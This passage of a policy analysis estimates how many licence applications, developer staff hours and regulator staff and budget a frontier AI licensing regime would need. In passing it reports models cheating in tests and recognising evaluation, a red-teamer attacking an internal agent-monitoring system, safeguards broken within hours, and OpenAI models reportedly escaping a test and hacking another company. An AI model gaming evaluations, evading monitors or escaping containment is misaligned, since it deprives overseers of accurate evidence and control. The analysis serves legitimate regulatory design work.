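Anthropic concluded that the threshold should be lower. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), warned that a rule based only on 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models. Anthropic had accepted that figure as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believed Anthropic trained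 its models more efficiently.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of the compute of leading models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he argues smaller developers would face costs that richer laboratories could easily absorb. He had already warned in October that a draft bill written by Anthropic would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

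His factor of a hundred is about right for GPT-6 Astra, but for most of the year's Claude models the gap is less than a factor of ten, and some of those were at the frontier too. His concern about small companies is more persuasive, though much depends on how a law defines a "large" developer. A revenue condition like California's would exempt most start-ups, at least until they grew.

### Raising or lowering the threshold

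Salvador recognised that a regulator with a fixed compute threshold faces pressure to raise it as more companies become able to afford large training runs, so that the number of applications stays manageable. The regulator also faces pressure to lower it, because potentially dangerous models could fall below the threshold as they need less compute.

The threshold could rise automatically if it were set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Epoch AI expects about 11 notable models a year to reach that level by 2030, with 3 in its conservative case and 56 in its aggressive one. GPT-6 Astra's training run is the largest known, so the threshold would now be 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the same as today's. But if the largest run grew 4.3-fold in the next year, in line with the trend since 2010, the threshold would rise to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and efficient developers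 could build still more capable models without a licence.

If the regulator instead wanted to keep covering every model as capable as one that needed 10^26 FLOP in mid-2024, the threshold would have to fall over time. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Salvador used, it would be about 8 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2026, close to Anthropic's proposal. If algorithmic progress were sixfold a year, it would be about 1.4 × 10^24 by then and would pass 10^23 in mid-2028. Epoch already knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, so the regulator would have to cover hundreds of models, many of them ordinary products by 2028.

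It may not need to go that far. When Salvador wrote, nobody had knowingly trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, so it was unclear whether such a model would be dangerous. If a regulator later found the capabilities of these models harmless, it could stop requiring licences for them and concentrate on models with newer capabilities. Salvador suggests letting the regulator raise or lower the threshold as it learns from completed cases. He also suggests tiers, with only a duty to report at the lowest and the full approval process at the highest. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) similarly recommends updating thresholds over time and combining them with other measures. Tiers seem the most promising option for limiting applications, because a company could report a model trained with 10^25 FLOP without waiting for approval, and the regulator could require a full application if the report gave it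 reason to.

### A low, a middle and a high number of applications

The uncertainty is too large for a single forecast, so it is better to estimate staff time for three cases:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| New covered models per developer, per year | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Filings per model | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Applications for new models | 10 | 40 | 240 |
| Renewals | 0 | 10 | 20 |
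| Applications for major changes | 0 | 20 | 120 |
| **Total applications per year** | **10** | **70** | **380** |
| Applications per developer | 2 | 7 | 19 |

The low case assumes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP combined with a revenue condition. It covers five companies, the four with the largest known runs plus Anthropic. Each has one covered model a year, which fits Belfield's expectation of one or two frontier runs per company. Each model needs a licence for training and another for release. Licences do not expire, and developers need only notify the regulator of changes. The low case would also apply if the regulator raised its threshold as the largest runs grew.

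In the middle case the threshold is still 10^26 FLOP, but there is no revenue condition. The 20 new models a year match Epoch's median projection for 2026. The figure of 10 developers is a guess within the government's range of zero to 15. Each developer renews a company licence once a year, and each new model leads to one further application after a major change, such as substantial post-training.

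The high case could result from a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or from one of 10^26 that nobody raised before the end of the decade. Epoch's median projection implies an average of 68 new models a year above 10^26 FLOP between the start of 2027 and the start of 2030. The high case assumes 60, since some would be outside the regulator's jurisdiction. Each model needs four permits, as in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model law, and two further applications for major changes. The total could be higher than this, since Epoch's aggressive scenario implies about 150 new models a year, which would mean more than 900 applications under the same rules.

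The high total is 38 times the low one. A factor of 12 comes from the number of new models, which depends on the industry as well as the threshold. The remaining factor of about three comes from the extra permits, renewals and reapplications, all of which legislators could remove without exempting any model.

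## Estimating the developer's work on an application

Total staff time is the number of applications multiplied by the hours a company spends on each one, but no frontier developer seems to have published time records for its regulatory work. The available evidence consists of official forecasts, a few prices, and the time outside testers have spent on new models, and the rest has to be assumed.

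The work divides into seven tasks. The last column is partly a guess, since companies organise themselves differently.

| Task | What the company produces | Who does most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the model and its planned training | Compute, schedule, intended capabilities | Research engineers |
| Reporting test results | Results, with the methods and tools used | Safety researchers |
| Documenting security | An account of how it protects the model from theft | Security staff |
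| Writing a safety case | A structured argument that the system is safe enough | Safety researchers, with lawyers and managers |
| Hosting outside evaluators | Access to the model and to internal information | Engineers and safety researchers |
| Answering questions | Corrections and clarifications | Compliance staff, with whoever knows the answer |
| Reporting changes | Notices of incidents and modifications | Compliance staff |

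### The closest official estimate

The nearest US figure comes from a reporting duty, which is lighter than a licence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have required companies to report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations and any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a 10^26-operation run would take under 12 days. Companies would also have had to report runs and clusters planned for the next six months.

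A company would have emailed BIS, which would then have asked about the training, the security of the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people look for flaws and harmful behaviour. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an answer BIS found incomplete, and seven days to reply to follow-up questions. If it later had nothing to report, it would only have had to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters. These duties cover five of the seven tasks, since BIS would not have asked for a safety case or sent in evaluators.

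BIS forecast that this rule would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 per company if there were 15, the figure that industry groups quote. That is 83 hours for each quarterly report, or about two weeks of one person's time. With five companies, it would be 250 hours per report. BIS had sent developers a compulsory survey on the same subjects in January 2024, so it may have had some experience to draw on, but it did not explain how it arrived at 5,000 hours or divide them among tasks.

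Two trade associations told BIS that the estimate was far too low. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wrote that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work, especially if companies had to report every quarter. The Software & Information Industry Association, SIIA (2024), called such reporting "considerably more time-intensive than estimated". Both appealed to their members' experience, but neither gave an alternative figure. They also had a reason to stress the burden, because both were asking for reports once or twice a year instead of four times.

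The complaint is still plausible, because two weeks is a short time for one person to gather facts from research, security and legal staff and have each of them check the result. SIIA also wanted companies to be able to explain their safety practices in open-ended answers, which would probably be more informative but take longer to write.

AEI cites one critic who did give a figure. Peko Wan, chief executive of the crypto payments company Pundi X, thought the rule could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. At $150 an hour, that would pay for 3,800 to 5,400 hours, at least 11 times the industry's 333. AEI does not show how Wan reached the figure, and Pundi X does not train frontier models, so the figure is weak evidence.

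Nobody will be able to settle the argument from experience, because the rule depended on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The rule seems to have been neither finalized nor formally withdrawn.

### What developers already have to write

Other laws already require some of the work in a licence application. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year, and to publish and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a model, and regularly summarise the risks of using their models internally. A company could copy much of this into an application, but not all of it, because a framework describes how the company manages risk in general and an application concerns one model.

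Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to read the RAISE bill, a similar law in New York, and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each year after that. Rinehart describes the first-year figure as effectively one full-time employee.

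These estimates have the same weakness as his earlier ones, and they cover an older version of the bill. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that legislators later brought the bill closer to California's law and narrowed the group of developers with the heaviest duties. The older version is still a useful comparison for a licence because it required outside audits, detailed testing records and yearly reviews, which is more than BIS had asked for.

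European figures mostly concern a different kind of product. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes no cost estimate. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that the code says only that assessing the most serious risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". The same article cites the German Federal Statistical Office, which in 2024 put the cost of compliance for a "high-risk" system at about $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year afterwards. Such systems are used in sensitive settings, such as screening job applicants. If all the money went on staff at $150 an hour, it would buy 4,000 hours initially and about 670 in each later year.

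*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a higher estimate, that the EU's AI Act could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system. That estimate dates from 2021, before the draft Act contained rules for general-purpose models. A few hundred thousand dollars may well be 17% of the cost of a small product, but that percentage doesn't apply to a model that costs hundreds of millions.

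### Testing the model and reporting the results

A developer tests its models anyway, so the licence adds the time needed to report the tests and to repeat any that fall short of the official standard. The report must include more than scores. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what a frontier assessment increasingly needs to disclose: the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. Without these details, a reviewer cannot tell whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because the test gave it too little time.

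Repeating a test also uses computing power. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a project that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 a run. However, running one frontier model through a single benchmark, GAIA, can cost $2,829. Another project found that the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how testers set up the model, so a regulator that prescribed the setup would also largely determine the cost.

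Even $2,829 pays for only about 19 hours of staff time. Tests of the most dangerous abilities can need much more expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a client had asked for a harder cybersecurity test that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal's team would have to buy information about the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten could cost $1 million, enough to pay for 6,700 hours of staff time. One frontier developer replied that its model could find new flaws by itself, which would avoid the purchase but raises problems for a safety test.

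Cheaper AI may not reduce these bills by much. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* reports that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. That would mainly help a company that repeated last year's test on a model no better than last year's. But a licence application concerns the newest model, which is usually expensive to run, and testers keep making their tests longer and harder as models improve.

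### Documenting security

There is almost no evidence on how long it takes developers to document their security. BIS wanted them to report physical and cybersecurity protections for both the training process and the finished weights, but did not separately estimate the time needed for this part of the report.

The best clue to how much work an application would take is a test of one company's defences. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. That is about 120 hours of work by one outsider on part of one company's systems. Anthropic's staff presumably also spent time arranging access and discussing the findings.

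A company that finds a vulnerability has to repair it, which may take far longer than describing it in the application. The time spent on the repair should not be counted in the application hours. The repair is a substantive compliance cost if the company would not have made it anyway.

### Writing a safety case

The application requiring the most work would include a safety case. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expect it to explain why the evidence shows that a model is safe enough for a particular use, not just list the developer's tests. A developer writes the safety case, an independent reviewer checks it, and a decision-maker such as the company's board or a regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead.

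Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imaginary model trained with 10^26 FLOP and open to anyone with a free online account. The developer first sets the objective that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below one in ten million per year. It then argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tries, and breaks this argument down into claims about particular dangerous abilities. Finally, it supplies evidence, including a report identifying the risks, a consultation with experts on where to set the limits, the test results, a report from outside red-teamers, and a forecast of how much the model could improve after release.

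A company that already managed risk well would have little of this to write from scratch. Buhl and colleagues distinguish the cost of raising risk management to the necessary standard, which only developers below that standard bear, from the cost of documentation, which all developers bear. Templates and shared guidance could reduce the cost of documentation. Some developers already produce similar documents. In 2026, for instance, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which METR reviewed.

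Fixed rules would often be cheaper for the developer. A company can more easily show that it ran ten prescribed tests than persuade an official that its model is safe, and it can be more certain of the outcome. Buhl and colleagues still favour safety cases for the highest-risk systems, partly because nobody knows exactly which tests to prescribe. A badly chosen rule could also cost more, because companies would have to do work that didn't improve safety.

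A safety case goes out of date. The imaginary one allows for a year of improvements in how people use the model, and for additional training with up to 10% of the original compute. Once the developer exceeds either allowance, it must prepare a new case. A company that kept improving a model through post-training might therefore need a new case more than once a year, although it could reuse much of the old text.

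Any estimate of the writing time also assumes that the developer has a convincing argument to write down. If a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, the developer can no longer argue that it isn't, and must instead show that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities in that way. Buhl and colleagues thought in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably for much more dangerous systems. The developer might then need years of research before it could finish the application, and the hours its staff spent writing would account for very little of the cost.

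### Hosting outside evaluators

Outside evaluators usually have a few days to a few weeks with a new model. The times below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Its author, miclchen, compiled them from public documents with the help of a Claude model and spot-checked the results.

| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
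| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Some of these tests were much shorter than the EU's code of practice recommends, which is at least 20 business days for most evaluations of serious risks. Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. Testers told Axios that they sometimes got days instead of the weeks they used to get, and that several groups often had to share one connection with a usage limit. A licensing law that guaranteed evaluators four weeks and proper access would give them better evidence, but it would also keep the developer's engineers busy for longer.

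The number of people a test occupies is harder to find out. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks testing GPT-5, with more than 70 experts taking part. Seventy people working full time for three weeks would spend 8,400 hours, though most of the experts presumably worked less. OpenAI's staff would have needed only a fraction of the testers' time to support them.

METR's experience gives some idea of what the host has to do. In February and March 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and a wide range of private information about how the company used and monitored them. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then decided which of its secrets METR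 could publish. METR thanked company staff for their "substantial effort" but did not record the hours. Since the process had no template, a second round should take less time.

METR also assessed each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. If a regulator did the same, a developer with three new models a year could host one long visit instead of three shorter ones.

Current prices are a poor guide to what evaluation would cost under a licence. METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. The US government also tests some models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Those companies therefore already do some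 of the work of hosting evaluators.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that government staff carry out all compulsory outside evaluations at first, because no healthy market of independent verifiers exists yet. Private verifiers could join later, and developers would then pay them through a fund run by the regulator, which is meant to keep verifiers independent of the companies they examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses the risks of letting the audited company pay, along with alternatives. No typical fee for a complete frontier audit seems to be public.

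### Answering questions and reporting changes

The regulator sends questions after the company has filed its application, and the work of answering them depends mainly on how complete the first answers were. Under the BIS proposal, a single round could have lasted 51 days: 30 for the main answers, 14 for corrections and seven for clarifications. CCIA wanted 60 days for the answers alone. A longer deadline would not necessarily reduce the hours of work, but it would let the company fit them around other projects.

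Deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter. California usually allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. The EU's code gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. ARI would add quarterly reports on how far a company has automated its own AI research, and a notice within four business days of any material change. It would also require each company to name an officer responsible for its safety framework.

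A notice of this kind may take only a few hours to write, but a company that has to send one within 24 hours needs somebody on call at weekends who knows what counts as an incident and has the authority to report it. The cost of keeping that person on call hardly changes with the number of incidents.

### Which tasks AI could make cheaper

All of these estimates assume that people do most of the work. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI systems to take over much of it. The two generally take opposite sides in debates over AI regulation, but agree that progress in AI will make some of that regulation cheaper to comply with.

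O'Keefe and Frazier reason that AI agents can do a growing range of computer tasks, and that much of compliance consists of such tasks. An agent could run safety benchmarks, attack another model to look for flaws, write up the results, file reports and correspond with the regulator. Some frontier developers already use automated red-teaming. O'Keefe and Frazier also think agents could handle many parts of cybersecurity, though a data centre would still need guards and locks.

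Other tasks are hard to automate. Some forms of red-teaming depend on people inventing new ways to misuse a model, and a law may require human judgement. Automation also cannot shorten a mandatory waiting period, such as six months before a developer may release a model's weights.

Checking will probably remain slow too. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat in tests and can learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them. If an AI system both runs the tests and drafts the safety case, a person at the company still has to check that the results are real before signing the application. Easier drafting could also lead companies to submit longer documents, or regulators to ask for them, which would offset some of the saving.

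O'Keefe and Frazier suggest writing the expected saving into law through an "automatability trigger", which would delay a requirement until a tool existed that could do most of the work. In their example, a law restricts the export of models that would help an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. It takes effect only once an official finds that an automated test can identify such models for no more than $10,000 each, with error rates of 1% or less. The trigger would protect small developers in particular, because it limits the cost for every company, not just those below a threshold. Its main weakness, they concede, is that models could gain a dangerous ability before a tool exists to detect it, and the law would then take effect too late.

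For an estimate made now, it seems best to calculate the hours without this saving, then again with a reduction. The official figures date from 2024 and probably reflect older ways of working, so the desk work may already take less time than estimates based on them, though nobody has measured how much less.

### Hours for a light filing and a full safety case

A licence could require anything from a short form to a full safety case, so the table below gives estimates for both. The light filing covers the same subjects as the BIS reports. Its low and high totals come from dividing 5,000 hours among 15 companies and among five, counting a company's whole year of reports as one application. This favours critics of the official figure, since BIS expected those hours to cover four reports. The split of hours among tasks is an assumption.

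There is no official estimate of the total hours for a full safety case, so the estimate here multiplies the number of people each task might need by the number of weeks it might take, at 40 hours a week. The low figures are for a developer that already tests and documents its models to nearly the required standard, and the high figures are for one that has to redo much of that work. Both exclude tests that the developer would have run anyway.

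| Task | Light filing (hours) | Full safety case (hours) | Staff assumed for the full case | Basis for the full case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the model and training | 80–200 | 160–640 | 2 people for 2 weeks, to 4 for 4 weeks | Assumed |
| Reporting test results | 80–300 | 320–2,400 | 4 for 2 weeks, to 10 for 6 weeks | Assumed |
| Documenting security | 80–200 | 160–960 | 2 for 2 weeks, to 6 for 4 weeks | Assumed |
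| Writing the safety case | 0 | 960–4,800 | 4 for 6 weeks, to 10 for 12 weeks | Assumed |
| Hosting outside evaluators | 0 | 80–960 | 2 for 1 week, to 6 for 4 weeks | Weeks sourced, staff assumed |
| Answering questions | 70–200 | 80–1,120 | 2 for 1 week, to 4 for 7 weeks | Seven weeks sourced, rest assumed |
| Reporting minor changes | 20–100 | 40–320 | 1 for 1 week, to 1 for 8 weeks | Assumed |
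| **Total** | **330–1,000 (sourced, except the choice of five companies)** | **1,800–11,200** | | **Mostly assumed** |

The low total for the full case is within Rinehart's range of 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the original RAISE bill, and the high total is about four times the top of that range. The gap seems reasonable, because a company applying for a licence has to convince an official before it can proceed. If AI halved the time for the first four tasks, the totals would fall to between 1,000 and 6,800 hours.

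The developer would also have to pay outsiders and cover computing costs. Three benchmark runs at the GAIA price would cost about $8,500, while buying ten unpublished software flaws could cost $1 million. A compulsory audit would add its own fees.

The four permits for one model would share most of their evidence, and a renewal might need only an update, so it makes sense to count one full safety case for each new model and treat the other applications as light filings. In the middle case from the count of applications, a developer makes seven applications a year for two new models, which would take between 5,250 and 27,400 hours. At about 1,800 working hours a year, that is the work of 3 to 15 people. In the high case, with 19 applications for three models, the upper figure is 49,600 hours, or about 28 people. If the regulator required a new safety case for each of the 19 applications, the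 upper figure could reach 212,800 hours, or about 118 people.

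## Estimating the regulator's staff and budget

The regulator has to read what developers submit, so its workload also starts from the number of applications:

Reviewers needed = (applications per year × hours per review) ÷ productive hours per person per year

A year of 40-hour weeks comes to 2,080 hours. Holidays, leave and sickness take up about 280 of them, and training and general meetings perhaps another 200, which leaves 1,600 for reviewing applications. A regulator that receives 20 applications a year and spends 2,000 hours on each therefore needs 20 × 2,000 ÷ 1,600 = 25 reviewers.

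The 2,000 hours per application are an assumption, equal to eight people working for just over six weeks. That is near the bottom of the 1,800 to 11,200 hours a developer might spend on a full safety case. Reviewers have to check the evidence and would probably repeat some of the tests, but they don't have to write the case. Regulators of drugs, reactors and aircraft know from experience how long a review takes, whereas a new AI regulator would have to guess at first.

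| Applications per year | Hours per review | Productive hours per person | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 25 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 13 |
| 60 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 75 |
| 20 | 500 | 1,600 | 6 |
| 20 | 6,000 | 1,600 | 75 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,300 | 31 |

Productive hours affect the estimate least because they can't vary much. The lower figure of 1,300 might apply in the first year or two, while new staff are learning the work.

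Many applications would not need a full review. If the regulator spent 2,000 hours on each new model but only 200 on each renewal, major change or additional permit, it would need 7, 31 and 115 reviewers in the low, middle and high cases from the count of applications. If it gave all 380 applications in the high case a full review, it would need 475 reviewers.

An annual average can also understate the staff needed when the law sets a deadline. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model law gives the regulator 60 days to decide, and one reviewer has about 263 productive hours in that time. A 2,000-hour review would therefore occupy nearly eight reviewers, and a team of 25 could handle three applications at once. That is just about enough if the 20 applications arrive evenly through the year. If five developers applied in the same week, the regulator would need 38 reviewers to meet every deadline.

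### The rest of the office

Reviewers are only part of the staff. Inspectors visit data centres and check that developers keep to their licence conditions. Lawyers draft the rules and defend refusals on appeal. Security staff protect the trade secrets in the applications and, if the regulator tests models itself, the model weights. The number of people needed for these jobs doesn't depend very closely on the number of applications.

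The regulator also needs a core of technical experts even when no application is pending, to design tests, follow new research and advise the government after an incident. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that a well-equipped US centre for testing AI models would need $24.6 million a year to develop tests and standards, compared with $13.7 million to run the tests and monitor the industry.

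IFP expects most of the development work to come early because it thinks a finished test can run for many years before needing a major update. That seems optimistic given how often testers have to make their tests harder, so it is safer to count the core experts as permanent staff.

For a regulator with 20 full reviews a year, the staff might look like this. Apart from the reviewers, the numbers are guesses.

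| Staff | Number | Varies with applications? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 25 | Yes |
| Core technical experts | 15 | Hardly |
| Inspectors | 6 | Partly |
| Lawyers | 5 | Partly |
| Security staff | 5 | Hardly |
| Managers and support staff | 9 | Partly |
| **Total** | **65** | |

### Turning staff into a budget

IFP also published enough of its method for others to reuse it. It starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary US federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and internal costs, which gives about $350,000 per employee. It adds 10% for other overheads, then increases the new total by 10% for contractors and grants and 8% for computing, which brings the annual cost per employee to about $454,000.

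| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 65 × $350,000 | $22.8 million |
| Other overheads | 10% of staff cost | $2.3 million |
| Contractors and grants | 10% of the above | $2.5 million |
| Computing | 8% of the same base | $2.0 million |
| **Total** | | **$29.5 million** |

IFP acknowledges that a single salary for everyone overstates administrators' pay and understates senior researchers' pay. The 8% for computing may be enough, even though it looks low for an AI regulator, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one.

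If the number of other employees stays at 40, the budget would be about $21 million in the low case, $32 million in the middle case and $70 million in the high case. The number of reviewers rises 16-fold from the low case to the high one, but the budget rises only a little over threefold. The high figure is probably too low, since 380 applications would also create more work for inspectors and lawyers. Even a regulator with very few applications would be fairly expensive to run.

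The largest item missing from this budget is a secure place to examine models. Some tests require the full model weights, and a regulator that holds copies of them becomes a target for foreign intelligence services. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a facility cut off from outside networks and built to RAND's fifth and highest security level. A cluster of 128 to 512 advanced chips might be enough, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models.

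The proposal estimates that setting up the whole centre, including the facility, would cost $155 million to $275 million. Spread over ten years, that adds $15.5 million to $27.5 million a year, bringing the illustrative annual total to about $45 million to $57 million. A regulator could save much of this by testing models on the developers' premises. But it would then depend on the security and cooperation of the companies it regulates, and could not easily bring in classified data, such as information about nuclear weapons. The Federation suggests using the Department of Energy's laboratories for less sensitive tests.

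### What existing bodies spend

Three public bodies already do some of a licensing authority's work, so their budgets offer a check on the estimate.

The US body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called CAISI. It is part of the Commerce Department and tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. IFP puts it at $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year because it includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years.

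Neither AI companies nor other federal officials are legally obliged to listen to CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the administration restricted them, but its results apparently had little influence on the decision. A licensing authority would have to make such decisions itself, give its reasons and defend them in court.

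The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, or about $88 million, and more than 100 technical staff. In July 2026, Transformer estimated that the institute had almost six times CAISSI's funding and over three times its staff. That funding ratio matches the $15 million figure for CAISSI rather than the $10 million one. The gap may soon widen, because in October the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the money covered four years, it would add £30 million a year.

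The British institute tests leading models before release and reports weaknesses to their developers. In one case, its staff broke through the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. It has no regulatory power, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports that its researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models. The institute, however, says it has "privileged access to their development approaches". It does not approve training runs, and a regulator that did would need more information than the institute seems to receive.

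Only the EU's AI Office has powers close to a licensing authority's. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But companies don't need the office's approval before they release a model. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the EU's AI Act generally exempts testing before release, so officials were unsure whether it covered OpenAI models that escaped from a test and hacked another company.

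The AI Office has more than 140 employees, but Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that only a little over 40 work in its AI safety unit. Days before the office's new powers to enforce the EU AI Act took effect, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that would use them. Fortune (2026) described 38 additional employees who would monitor AI companies, though these may be largely the same team. The office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

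| | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | More than 100 technical staff | More than 140, about 40 of them in AI safety |
| Budget | $10 million a year, or $15 million with the loan | £66 million a year | €46.5 million, as reported in 2025 |
| Tests models | Yes, by agreement | Yes, by agreement | Yes, and can insist on it |
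| Can fine developers | No | No | Yes |
| Approves training or release | No | No | No |

The $29.5 million in the illustration is two or three times CAISSI's budget but a third of the UK institute's. The institute's budget comes to as much as $880,000 per technical employee, almost double the $454,000 in the illustration, partly because it also pays for research grants and support staff. The institute also has priority access to public supercomputers, and its budget may not cover the full cost of that access.

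The illustration is probably too low, because the UK institute spends three times as much and decides no applications. IFP estimates that a well-equipped centre would cost $84 million a year. Adding the 25 reviewers, six inspectors and five lawyers from the illustration would bring the total to about $100 million, though it could be lower because some of the centre's evaluators could double as reviewers. A plausible range for 20 full reviews a year is $30 million to $100 million, excluding the cost of a new secure facility.

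### What American lawmakers have considered

Half of the funding amounts being discussed in Washington are below that range, and all of them are for a testing centre with no power to license models.

| Proposal | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Up to $20 million |
| IFP's minimal centre | $26 million |
| President's budget request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's well-equipped centre | $84 million |
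| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | About $100 million |
| Federation of American Scientists' proposal | $67 million to $155 million, plus setup |

When a bill authorises spending, Congress still has to appropriate the money separately. According to Transformer, members of the House tried to get more money for the centre under the AI Security and Innovation Act, but a procedural rule stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million.

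The draft Great American AI Act comes closest to licensing. Under the draft, CAISSI would license the private auditors who check frontier developers, although the developers would not need a licence and could ignore their auditors' recommendations. Licensing a few audit firms should take far fewer staff than reviewing every model, but the $100 million would not include the auditors' fees.

It may also be simpler for the government to do the assessments itself. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that private assessors are useful when officials have too many cases to handle, and that there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors could start sooner and would not depend on fees from the companies they assess. The argument for using private firms would be much stronger if the number of applications approached the high case.

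### New York's office

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes a reporting duty and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it. Large frontier developers will fund the office through charges divided among them.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the office's work. Every three months, each large developer sends the office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. Developers also send it their incident reports, and the large ones file a statement of ownership every two years. The office can write further rules, impose fines of $1,000 a day for a missing ownership statement, and accept compliance with equivalent federal rules in place of the state's. From 2028 it must report to the governor and legislature. The state's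 attorney general handles the larger penalties, of up to $3 million.

Five large developers would send the office 20 risk summaries a year, the same as the number of applications in the licensing illustration. If officials spent 100 hours on each, the office would need one or two reviewers instead of 25. It would need fewer mostly because officials would not have to decide whether each model is safe enough to release. They could ask about a worrying summary without settling that question first.

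The office would still need lawyers to write rules, a secure system for confidential reports, and somebody on duty to receive urgent ones. With 15 employees at the federal cost of $454,000 each, it would spend $6.8 million a year. Split equally among the five developers, that is about $1.4 million each.

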